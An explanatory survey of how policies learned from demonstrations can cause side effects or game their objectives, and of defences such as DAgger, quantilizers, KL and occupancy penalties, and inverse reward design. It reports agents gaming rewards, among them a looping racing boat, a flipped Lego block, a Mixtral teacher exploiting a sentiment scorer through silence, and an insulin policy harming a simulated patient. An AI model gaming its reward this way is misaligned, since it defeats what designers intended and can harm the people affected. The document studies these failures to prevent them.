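# Specification gaming and side-effect avoidance in policies learned from demonstrations

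## How a policy can copy its demonstrations and still do harm

Imitation learning methods train a machine from recordings of a demonstrator doing a task. The demonstrator may be a person steering a robot arm by remote control, or another program. Engineers use these methods when a task is easier or safer to show than to describe in code. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the machine's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A policy can reproduce the demonstrated task and still damage things that nobody meant it to touch.

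A simulated robot arm is instructed to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a white bottle is resting on the can. The arm moves the can to the plate, and the bottle falls. The scoring program records a success because it checks only where the can ends up. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, a benchmark for robot safety, call a run like this an unsafe success because it passes the task's success test but violates a separate safety condition. The arm could have put the can in the same place safely by moving the bottle first.

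### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such tasks as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (everything relevant about the world at one moment), a set of actions, and a starting state. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R assigns a number to what happens at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of action a in state s. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more total reward.

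Suppose a robot has to cross a room to reach a door, a vase stands on the shortest path, and walking round it takes two extra steps. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds in which an agent typically earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 point per step. Under that reward, the robot scores two points more by walking through the vase than by walking round it. Because the reward has no term for vases, any saving in steps favours walking through it.

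### Two routes from demonstrations to behaviour

Demonstrations contain states and actions but no rewards. Behaviour cloning does without the reward altogether and treats imitation as a prediction problem: given the state, guess what the demonstrator did. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) sets the method up in exactly this way, in a decision process with no reward function. Training looks for the policy that minimises

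L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

where N is the number of recorded state–action pairs, sᵢ and aᵢ are the state and the demonstrator's action in pair number i, the sum runs over all the pairs, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, typically the weights of a neural network. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 1, that pair adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *Ratatouille* (2025), a study of robots that drive among pedestrians, uses the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one.

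This objective averages the loss over all steps and weights each step equally, and both properties matter for safety. If a recording has 200 steps and the demonstrator steps around the vase in just one of them, a policy that assigns that sidestep a probability of only 0.5 adds 0.69/200, or about 0.0035, to its average loss. The same uncertainty about a step across bare floor would add the same amount.

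Training with squared error can also make a policy average strategies that don't mix. If half the demonstrators pass the vase on the left and half on the right, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is midway between the two, straight into the vase. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats this averaging of distinct strategies as a separate source of error. A policy can avoid it by outputting a probability distribution that can have two peaks.

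Inverse reinforcement learning takes the longer way round. It infers the reward function that best explains the observed behaviour, and then trains an agent to maximise that learned reward. A widely used version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that demonstrators favour high-reward behaviour without always finding the best. In the notation of *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), lightly simplified, the probability of a whole run ξ is

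P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Here φ(ξ) is a list of feature counts for the run, for example steps on carpet and vases broken. The weights w state how much reward each feature carries, so w · φ(ξ) is the run's total reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ) over all possible runs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A run worth two points more than another is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Learning picks the weights under which the demonstrations ξᵢ are most probable, by maximising

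ℓ(w) = Σ log P(ξᵢ | w) = Σ (w · φ(ξᵢ) − log Z(w))

and a reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward under the weights it found:

π̂ = argmax E(Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; ŵ))

where ŵ are the fitted weights, R is the reward they define, the argmax runs over policies, the sum runs over the time steps t of a run, and E denotes the average over the runs that a policy produces.

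To fit the reward, the learner compares how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations with how often the current weights predict it, and shifts the feature's weight to close the gap. If the current weights predict a broken vase in one run out of ten and the demonstrators never break any, the learner lowers the weight on broken vases, and the learned reward comes to penalise breakage. If the vase stands in a corner that no direct path crosses, the predicted and observed counts are both already close to zero, so the weight hardly changes.

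### Specification gaming and side effects

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies an objective's literal specification "without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without putting it on the blue block.

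Specification gaming is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases by the source of the fault. The scoring rule may be flawed, as with the Lego block, or the rule may be reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing constraint that lets the agent bypass the challenge. The boundary is fuzzy because the rewards and environment together make up the task. Krakovna and colleagues likewise count the choice of training environment as part of the specification.

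A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the objective did not cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes side effects from reward hacking using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot hacks its reward if it earns points for seeing no mess and switches off its vision. It causes a side effect if it knocks over a vase because that makes the cleaning faster. In the vase example, the robot does clean the office. The designer described the task adequately but, by leaving out everything else, implied an indifference to vases that the designer did not feel.

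Leike and colleagues treat side effects and specification gaming as the same kind of problem. Each of their test worlds has a visible reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which scores what the designer wanted. When the two differ, they call it a specification problem. With side effects, the visible reward scores the task correctly but omits something else the designer wanted, while with gaming it scores the task itself incorrectly.

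The distinction between gaming and unsafe success weakens if "the intended outcome" includes everything the designer would have wanted. No designer intends for a bottle to fall, so every unsafe success would then also count as gaming. It is still useful to ask whether the policy completed the task itself, because the two failures need different fixes. A better description of stacking would have prevented the Lego trick, but even an exact description of how a can should sit on a plate wouldn't keep the policy from knocking over a bottle, because it doesn't cover bottles.

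### What a policy without a reward can satisfy

A cloned policy has no reward, which gaming seems to require, but it does have two specifications. Its training loss specifies agreement with the recorded actions, and its success test specifies an end state. A policy can meet one and fail the other. *Physical AI* warns that a low loss on held-back demonstrations does not guarantee that the robot completes the task, so developers also run the policy from start to finish and apply the success test.

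The training loss and the success test can both miss whether a policy takes care around its surroundings. The loss reflects the demonstrator's care only as far as it shows in the recorded actions, and the success test usually leaves care out by design. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. The standard test checks only whether the goal condition was met before time ran out, so a robot can pass after slamming a bottle into a shelf or sweeping a salt shaker off the counter. *SafeVLA-Bench* therefore reports a success-but-unsafe rate next to the success rate. If a policy succeeds in 90 runs out of 100 and violates a safety condition in 30 of those 90, its success rate is 90 per cent, but its rate of safe success is 60 per cent.

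Harm from a cloned policy still differs from reward hacking in how it arises. A reinforcement learning agent tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well on its reward, so it tends to find loopholes. A cloned policy's training never uses the success test, so the arm may pull the can from under the bottle without any search for a loophole having taken place. Developers can reintroduce some of that pressure when they select policies. A team that trains twenty and keeps the one with the highest success rate has optimised against the test, if only weakly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes learning to exploit a faulty reward during training from exploiting a faulty task description during deployment. The deployment sense depends only on how the behaviour relates to the task description, so it can apply to a policy that never received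 a reward.

### Four causes of harm

Sometimes the demonstrations themselves contain the harm. If the demonstrator clips the vase on the way to the door, the policy learns to clip vases, and training it to copy more exactly makes it repeat the damage more reliably. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a real robot running a policy cloned from unfiltered demonstrations often spilled water on a laptop or pushed a fragile bottle off a shelf.

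A policy can also copy a demonstrator's careful behaviour without learning what prompted it. If the demonstrator steps round a vase that is always in the same place, the policy may learn to swerve at that spot on the floor, even when the vase is elsewhere. The spot is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with good behaviour in the training data but doesn't cause it. Prediction error on similar recordings cannot expose the mistake, because the vase is at that spot in all of them. Recordings contain far more than the task needs, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, counts finding the parts worth imitating among the central difficulties of learning from demonstrations.

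A third possibility is that the demonstrations never included the hazard. If every recorded walk crossed an empty room, the data contain no example of what to do about a vase. This gap between the situations in training and those the policy meets later is called distribution shift, and the policy's own actions can cause it. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) explains that cloning minimises error over the situations the demonstrator's behaviour produces, but the robot has to act in the situations its own behaviour produces. A slightly crooked grasp, for example, leads to a view that no recording contains, so the robot's next action is a worse guess and it drifts further from the demonstrations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that some unusual states appear in the data only because the demonstrator slipped, so the policy's few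 examples of them may be poor ones.

The last cause arises in inverse reinforcement learning, when the inferred reward is wrong and an optimiser exploits the error. For example, if the demonstrators happened to walk on carpet, the learned reward might increase with every step on carpet, and the agent would take the longest carpeted route, even through the vase. Such errors are hard to rule out. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the known result that many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy, so even complete knowledge of the demonstrator's behaviour would leave the reward undetermined. Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in the demonstrated room can lead to different behaviour once the room changes.

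Optimisation then magnifies any error. Amodei and colleagues note that a learned reward over many variables can be hacked if it is absurdly high along even one of them. A strong algorithm is more likely than a weak one to find these erroneously high rewards, and Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve.

These failures can look identical from the outside. When a bottle falls, the demonstrators may have been careless with stacked objects, they may have been careful while the policy picked up the wrong cue, or they may never have handled a stack at all. A remedy for one cause can be useless for another. Collecting more recordings of the same sort does not correct harmful behavior already in them, and using a more careful demonstrator does not help with a hazard that never comes up in the demonstrations.

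In each case the learner lacks information about which effects people do not want, and researchers disagree about where that information should come from. Some think the demonstrator's behaviour already contains most of it, so a policy should stay close to what the demonstrator did and avoid optimising beyond it. Others would infer what people care about from what they do, what they never do and the state in which they leave their surroundings. A third approach is to add an impact penalty, which subtracts reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own future options, whatever the task. A fourth is to repair the demonstrations by removing harmful recordings and adding ones that show hazards handled well.

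## The case for staying close to the demonstrator

Someone who has to move a can with a bottle resting on it will normally take the bottle off first. If a demonstrator does this, the recording includes the precaution, and nobody has to write a rule about bottles. Careful people take many precautions that they could not list if asked. A policy that acts as they would, in the situations they would get into, should cause about as much harm as they do, so its designers don't need a list of harms. On this view, the danger comes from optimising for a higher score, which can lead to behaviour that no demonstrator would have shown.

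OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an early statement of the idea, describes a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course. A reinforcement learning agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The first remedy OpenAI listed was learning from demonstrations, because nearly all people would try to finish the race and a policy that copied them would try too.

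### How copying errors add up

No policy copies perfectly, so the argument needs a limit on what imperfect copying can cost. Suppose a task takes H steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the cloned policy picks a different action with probability ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

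J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + H²ε

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π\*) is the demonstrator's. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake. The other comes from distribution shift, since in the worst case one mistake leads to another at every remaining step. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the extra cost could reach 40 out of a possible 200.

The bound is appealing for safety because it holds for any cost function with values between 0 and 1, including one that counts broken vases, wet laptops or something nobody has thought of yet. But a cost of 1 represents the worst thing that can happen in a single step, so if that is a fire, the bound of 40 allows for forty fires.

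Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with an ordinary cloned policy. The engineers run that policy, record the states it gets into, and ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each one. They add the answers to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat. The policy therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. With enough rounds, the bound becomes

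J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uHε + a constant

where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If u is 5, the 40 in the example shrinks to 1, plus the constant.

The advantage over plain cloning then depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. A driver who drifts out of lane can steer back within a few steps, so u is small. A broken vase can't be restored. If the cost function counts the breakage once, u may still be small, but if it counts the breakage again at every later step, u can be as large as H and the advantage disappears. DAgger also has to let an unfinished policy act, so some vases may break during training. Ross and colleagues let the demonstrator keep partial control in early rounds because the first policies make the most mistakes.

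For more than a decade these results suggested that learning from recordings alone was fundamentally worse than learning with a demonstrator on call. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is smaller. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the −log π(a | s) of the earlier formula. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

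shortfall in reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward that a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the policy loses at most about 14 per cent of R. The number of steps in the task, H, affects the bound only through R. If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals H, so the shortfall grows in proportion to H rather than its square.

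The proof works by comparing whole runs. The policy and the demonstrator behave identically until their first disagreement, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever is in control. A policy that would match every action in 99 per cent of the demonstrator's runs will therefore also match the demonstrator throughout 99 per cent of its own runs. In each of the remaining runs it can lose at most R. The older bound is still correct, because an error rate of one in 1,000 per step can produce a mistake in as many as a fifth of 200-step runs.

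Foster and colleagues' result depends on conditions that human demonstrators rarely meet. The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's own, and the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If the demonstrator's choices vary and rewards arrive at every step, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of H, even when the learner can query the demonstrator. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the shortfall, but the demonstrators were neural networks with the same architecture as the imitators. A person steering a robot arm varies from one run to the next, and no network can reproduce their behavior exactly.

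All these bounds also compare the policy with the demonstrator only in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, so they don't limit what a policy does in a kitchen with a hazard that the recorded kitchen lacked.

### Sampling from the demonstrator's better actions

By design, pure imitation cannot outperform the demonstrator. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over the actions that a demonstrator might take, ranks them by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and samples at random from those. An action can be a whole plan.

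Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property behind the safety guarantee. If the demonstrator takes action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. With q = 0.1, for example, the quantilizer throws away nine tenths of the demonstrator's probability and multiplies the rest by ten so that it adds up to one. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the demonstrator, so the expected cost is at most ten times the demonstrator's, whatever the cost measures.

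If a demonstrator makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it at most once in 1,000 tries, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 100. The quantilizer reaches these limits when the mistake scores well, as walking through the vase does, and so falls in the top tenth or hundredth of the demonstrator's actions. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action might make the mistake every time. Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves a higher expected score under the same cap on how much more likely any action can become.

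The cap applies to each choice separately, and MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a robot quantilizes three successive steps with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely (10 × 10 × 10). *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decision problems with a polynomial-time algorithm.

Quantilizing is also limited by what the score leaves out. Carey splits the true value of an action into the designer's score and a hidden part. Quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee when the hidden part can make an action far worse than its score but not far better. Broken vases fit that description, but rare precautions may not. A demonstrator who checks the gas tap once in 10,000 runs loses time on that run, so a quantilizer may discard the check. If hidden values can be unboundedly good as well as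 bad, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds the practical condition that people must put everything important into either the score or their demonstrations.

Carey's experiments were less encouraging than the theory. The three test tasks had deliberately flawed scores. One of them rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the agent trained purely on that score leaned over and fell. On true performance, the quantilizers beat the pure optimisers in all three tasks, but only a quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping robot clearly beat plain imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers cloned the best-scoring recordings, so a small q also left little data. With q = 0.1, for example, only 38 of the 380 pinball recordings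 would remain.

### Asking for help

A learner that has never seen a vase has no basis for guessing what the demonstrator would do about one, but it can detect its own uncertainty. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that uses this uncertainty to decide when to defer to the demonstrator. The imitator keeps many possible models of the demonstrator and updates the probability of each from the actions it observes. At each step, it considers the most probable models and gives every action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

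Suppose three plausible models assign a sidestep probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and walking straight on probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest values for the two actions, 0.6 and 0.1, add up to 0.7, so the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the models' probabilities are identical, it never asks. It therefore asks most in unfamiliar situations, where no data has narrowed the differences between the models' predictions.

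In a toy example, the imitator stood in for a travel agent whose three clients would quit if their restaurant recommendations were clearly wrong. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client quit. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that the requests become rarer over time and that events the demonstrator makes very unlikely stay unlikely when the imitator acts. Unlike earlier results, theirs do not assume that the world restarts after each run, which matters when a robot can do irreversible damage, such as breaking a vase.

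The guarantee is looser than a quantilizer's. Its limit on the probability of a harmful event falls only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator, so making the event a thousand times rarer for the demonstrator lowers the limit by less than a factor of a thousand. The guarantee also requires that one of the models is exactly right, that the designers can estimate the probability they gave it at the start, and that someone is available to answer queries.

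### Penalties for leaving a cloned policy

In practice, developers more often train a policy on a reward and subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy, such as a cloned one. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the base policy and the sum runs over actions. It is zero when the two are identical. It is infinite if the new policy ever does something to which the base policy gives a probability of exactly zero. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution:

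π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β)

The new policy is the base policy with each action's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the base policy walks through the vase once in 10,000 runs, saving two steps worth 2 points. If β is 1, the shortcut becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the safe route, but remains rare. If β is 0.2, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the agent breaks the vase in roughly 69 per cent of runs. A KL penalty lacks the quantilizer's cap, which holds however high the shortcut scores, so a large enough error in the reward can make even a very rare shortcut likely.

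### Why unprecedented situations weaken the penalty

Language-model developers commonly use this penalty to keep a model close to the predictive model that reward training started from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty becomes unreliable against an advanced optimiser when the base policy is only a learned imitation of someone trustworthy.

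One problem is that a policy can be close to the clone without being close to the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never walks through the vase but the clone does so with probability 0.001. Giving the right action a probability of 0.999 instead of 1 adds only about 0.001 to the logarithmic loss, so training does little to correct the error. A new policy that breaks the vase just as often has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the demonstrator. An optimiser can then build on the clone's small errors.

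New situations make this much worse. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computer program that might describe the demonstrator and gives shorter ones higher prior probability. Suppose we add a clause to any such program that makes it maximise reward after some new event, such as the first power cut. Until there is a power cut, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data from before then can change their relative probability. The altered program is less probable only because it is longer. If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the altered program has about one millionth of the original's probability, and an agent that waits for a power cut can switch to maximising reward with about 20 bits of divergence, or 14 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Its later actions add almost no further divergence.

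The demonstrator might never behave like that, but the imitator must still give it some probability. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extremely slowly. Limiting total variation distance, another standard measure of closeness, would be even worse, because the only actions that gain probability under such a limit are those that maximise the flawed reward.

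To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, they trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral. The agent earned more reward when an automatic sentiment scorer rated the student's replies as more positive, and it had a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They chose a budget because they had found that an ordinary penalty either failed to restrain the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy or stopped it from learning at all.

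With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student fell silent too, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5, which the agent could collect repeatedly. Starting the silence used most of the budget, and continuing it used very little. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the original model's teaching in about 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 per cent with the 20-nat agents. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, so the total divergence over a conversation matters more than the average per word.

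A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from that of real teachers than from the base model's. The experiment supports the part of the theory in which an optimiser pushes an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour. It does not test the step about unprecedented events, and the silence it produced is far less serious than a catastrophe.

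Cohen and colleagues fix this by using the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those it considers, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, and the rule excludes any action the demonstrator would never take. They sum up the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The proposal remains theoretical because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a useful scale. An agent held to the rule would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

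### Comparing the states a policy reaches

A penalty on actions can also miss harm that builds up slowly. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent chose insulin doses under a reward that overweighted the price of insulin. It could give slightly less than the base policy at each step, staying close to that policy's actions while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this case in *Correlated Proxies* to argue for comparing policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each combination of state and action.

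They define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If r is the correlation, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

with each gain measured against the base policy in standard deviations. The χ² divergence compares the two occupancy measures, and it reacts far more strongly than KL to places the base policy rarely goes. A state that the new policy visits 1,000 times as often as the base policy counts for 999 in χ² but only 6.9 in KL. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss. Laidlaw and colleagues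 also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

They then trained policies on flawed rewards in five settings. The figures below are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
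| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the one it started from. The KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse but did not usefully improve insulin dosing, while the occupancy penalty improved it greatly. The chatbot gives a single response, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy, and the chatbot row reflects only the switch from KL to χ².

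These are best-case figures, because each entry uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer with a flawed reward cannot measure the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the same framework, gives the theoretical penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The weaker the correlation, the closer the policy should stay to the demonstrator. Developers have to estimate r, however, because they have not been able to specify the true reward.

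Staying close to the demonstrator also limits good changes, not just bad ones. In the insulin simulation, a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −43.4, so the occupancy penalty sacrificed little reward. In the pandemic simulation, such a policy scored −2.7, compared with −11.2 under the penalty. Much better policies existed there, but they were far from the base policy, and a measure of distance cannot distinguish improvements the demonstrator never thought of from harmful behavior.

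## The case for inferring what the demonstrator wanted but did not show

Someone who watches a colleague carry a can carefully past a row of bottles will guess that the colleague would be careful around a laptop, even if they have never seen this happen. Behaviour is evidence about preferences, and preferences also apply to situations in which nobody has yet acted. On this view, a learner should infer which preferences would explain what people did, and remain uncertain when several explanations fit the evidence.

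Accounting for uncertainty about what the demonstrator wanted matters as much as inferring it. An agent that maximises a single learned reward treats breaking a vase in an unvisited corner as harmless, although the demonstrations contain no evidence about whether the demonstrator would mind.

### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this idea to rewards that people write by hand. A designer typically writes a reward, watches what the robot does on a training map, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks right. The result is trustworthy only for the kinds of situation on that map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as a clue to the true one. They assume that a designer with true weights w\* writes the weights w̃ with probability

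P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

where φ̃ is the list of average feature counts that the robot produces on the training map when it follows w̃. The product w\* · φ̃ is then the true reward that the robot earns in training, and β measures how reliably the designer picks rewards that do well. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here P(w) is the prior probability that w is the true reward. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. This corrects for candidate rewards under which any choice would have looked good.

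Z̃(w) takes a great deal of computation because each possible written reward requires solving a planning problem. One shortcut is to use a random sample of these rewards. Another replaces Z̃(w) with Z(w) raised to the power β, where Z(w) is the sum over runs from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The formula then matches what that method would give after β demonstrations with average feature counts φ̃. In effect, the robot follows the written reward on the training map, counts the features, and treats the result as the average of β human demonstrations. Greater trust in the designer corresponds to a larger β.

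The same reasoning therefore applies to real demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) generalizes this link by treating demonstrations, corrections, written rewards and even the state of a room as choices from a set of options, where people are more likely to choose better options.

### Why the robot goes round the lava

Suppose a robot has to reach a target and loses 1 point for every step. On the training map, the short route takes 6 steps, 4 of them on grass, and the long route takes 10 steps on dirt. The designer has tried two rewards, one favoring each route, and kept the one that makes the robot take the long route.

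If grass is harmless, the short way is worth −6 and the long way −10, so with β = 1 the designer would have kept the long-way reward with probability 0.018. If each step on grass loses 2 extra points, the short way is worth −14 and the probability rises to 0.982. The designer's choice therefore multiplies the odds of "grass is bad" over "grass is harmless" by about 55.

The training map contains no lava, so each route has the same value whether lava is harmless or carries a penalty of 100 points a step. Both hypotheses therefore predict the designer's choice equally well, and the posterior over them equals the prior. The same is true for the pretended demonstrations, because no run on the training map touches lava.

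On a new map, a 6-step route crosses one cell of lava and a 10-step route avoids it. If the prior gives "lava is terrible" a probability of 1 per cent, the expected value of the short route is −7, and a robot that maximises expected reward walks through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expectation amounts to planning with the average weights, which throws the uncertainty away. They instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the run whose worst case is best:

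ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w · φ(ξ)

The worst case is −106 through the lava and −10 around it, so the robot takes the detour. This works only if the sample includes at least one candidate in which lava is terrible. If such candidates have a probability of 1 per cent, 100 random draws would include none about 37 per cent of the time.

Planning worked better when the worst case was taken separately at each step rather than once for the whole run, because no single sampled candidate then has to assign low reward to every kind of terrain. The planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can change which run has the best worst case, even though it doesn't affect which has the highest expected reward. The most successful reference point was the average feature counts from training, which makes a very uncertain robot fall back on imitating behaviour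 from the training map.

### What happened in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They compared their robot with one that took the written reward literally and counted the runs in which each stepped on lava.

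In the simplest version, the robot could recognise all four terrain types, including lava, and inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably kept it off the lava. Another version simulated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but on the test maps lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava. Rewards based on either sensor explained the training behaviour equally well, so a robot planning for the worst case preferred the real target, where the sensors agreed.

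In these versions, the robot already had a feature for what its designer had forgotten. In the harder versions, the robot couldn't observe the terrain type directly. It instead observed 50 numbers for each cell, whose averages and spread depended on the terrain. The designer scored the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and turned those scores into a reward in one of two ways.

When the designer fitted a linear reward directly to the raw numbers, inverse reward design worked almost as well as in the simple versions. Many rewards fitted the three known terrains equally well but assigned different values to readings typical of lava, so the planner avoided those readings.

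When the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then rewarded the labels, every method stepped on lava more often. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target. Inverse reward design also had to fit a linear reward on the raw numbers to behaviour based on these labels, and the two match poorly. A household robot that uses a neural network for vision is probably closer to the classifier version, so this weaker result is more relevant to such robots.

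The method also needs the true reward, or something near it, to be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot received terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would capture what the designer wanted. They also simulated the designers, whose errors were random and independent, whereas a real designer may forget the same thing every time.

### Avoiding unfamiliar good things

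Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that a robot using their own planner will avoid everything it is unsure about, which includes lava but also "a giant pot of gold". Worst-case planning cannot distinguish the two because the training behaviour gives no evidence about either. Such a robot might get very little done in a home, where unfamiliar objects are common.

One answer is to make caution adjustable. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compare a car that detects an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum cleaner can carry on. Their method maximises a blend of expected reward and conditional value at risk, which is the average reward over the worst fraction of cases. The user chooses the fraction and how to weight the two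 measures.

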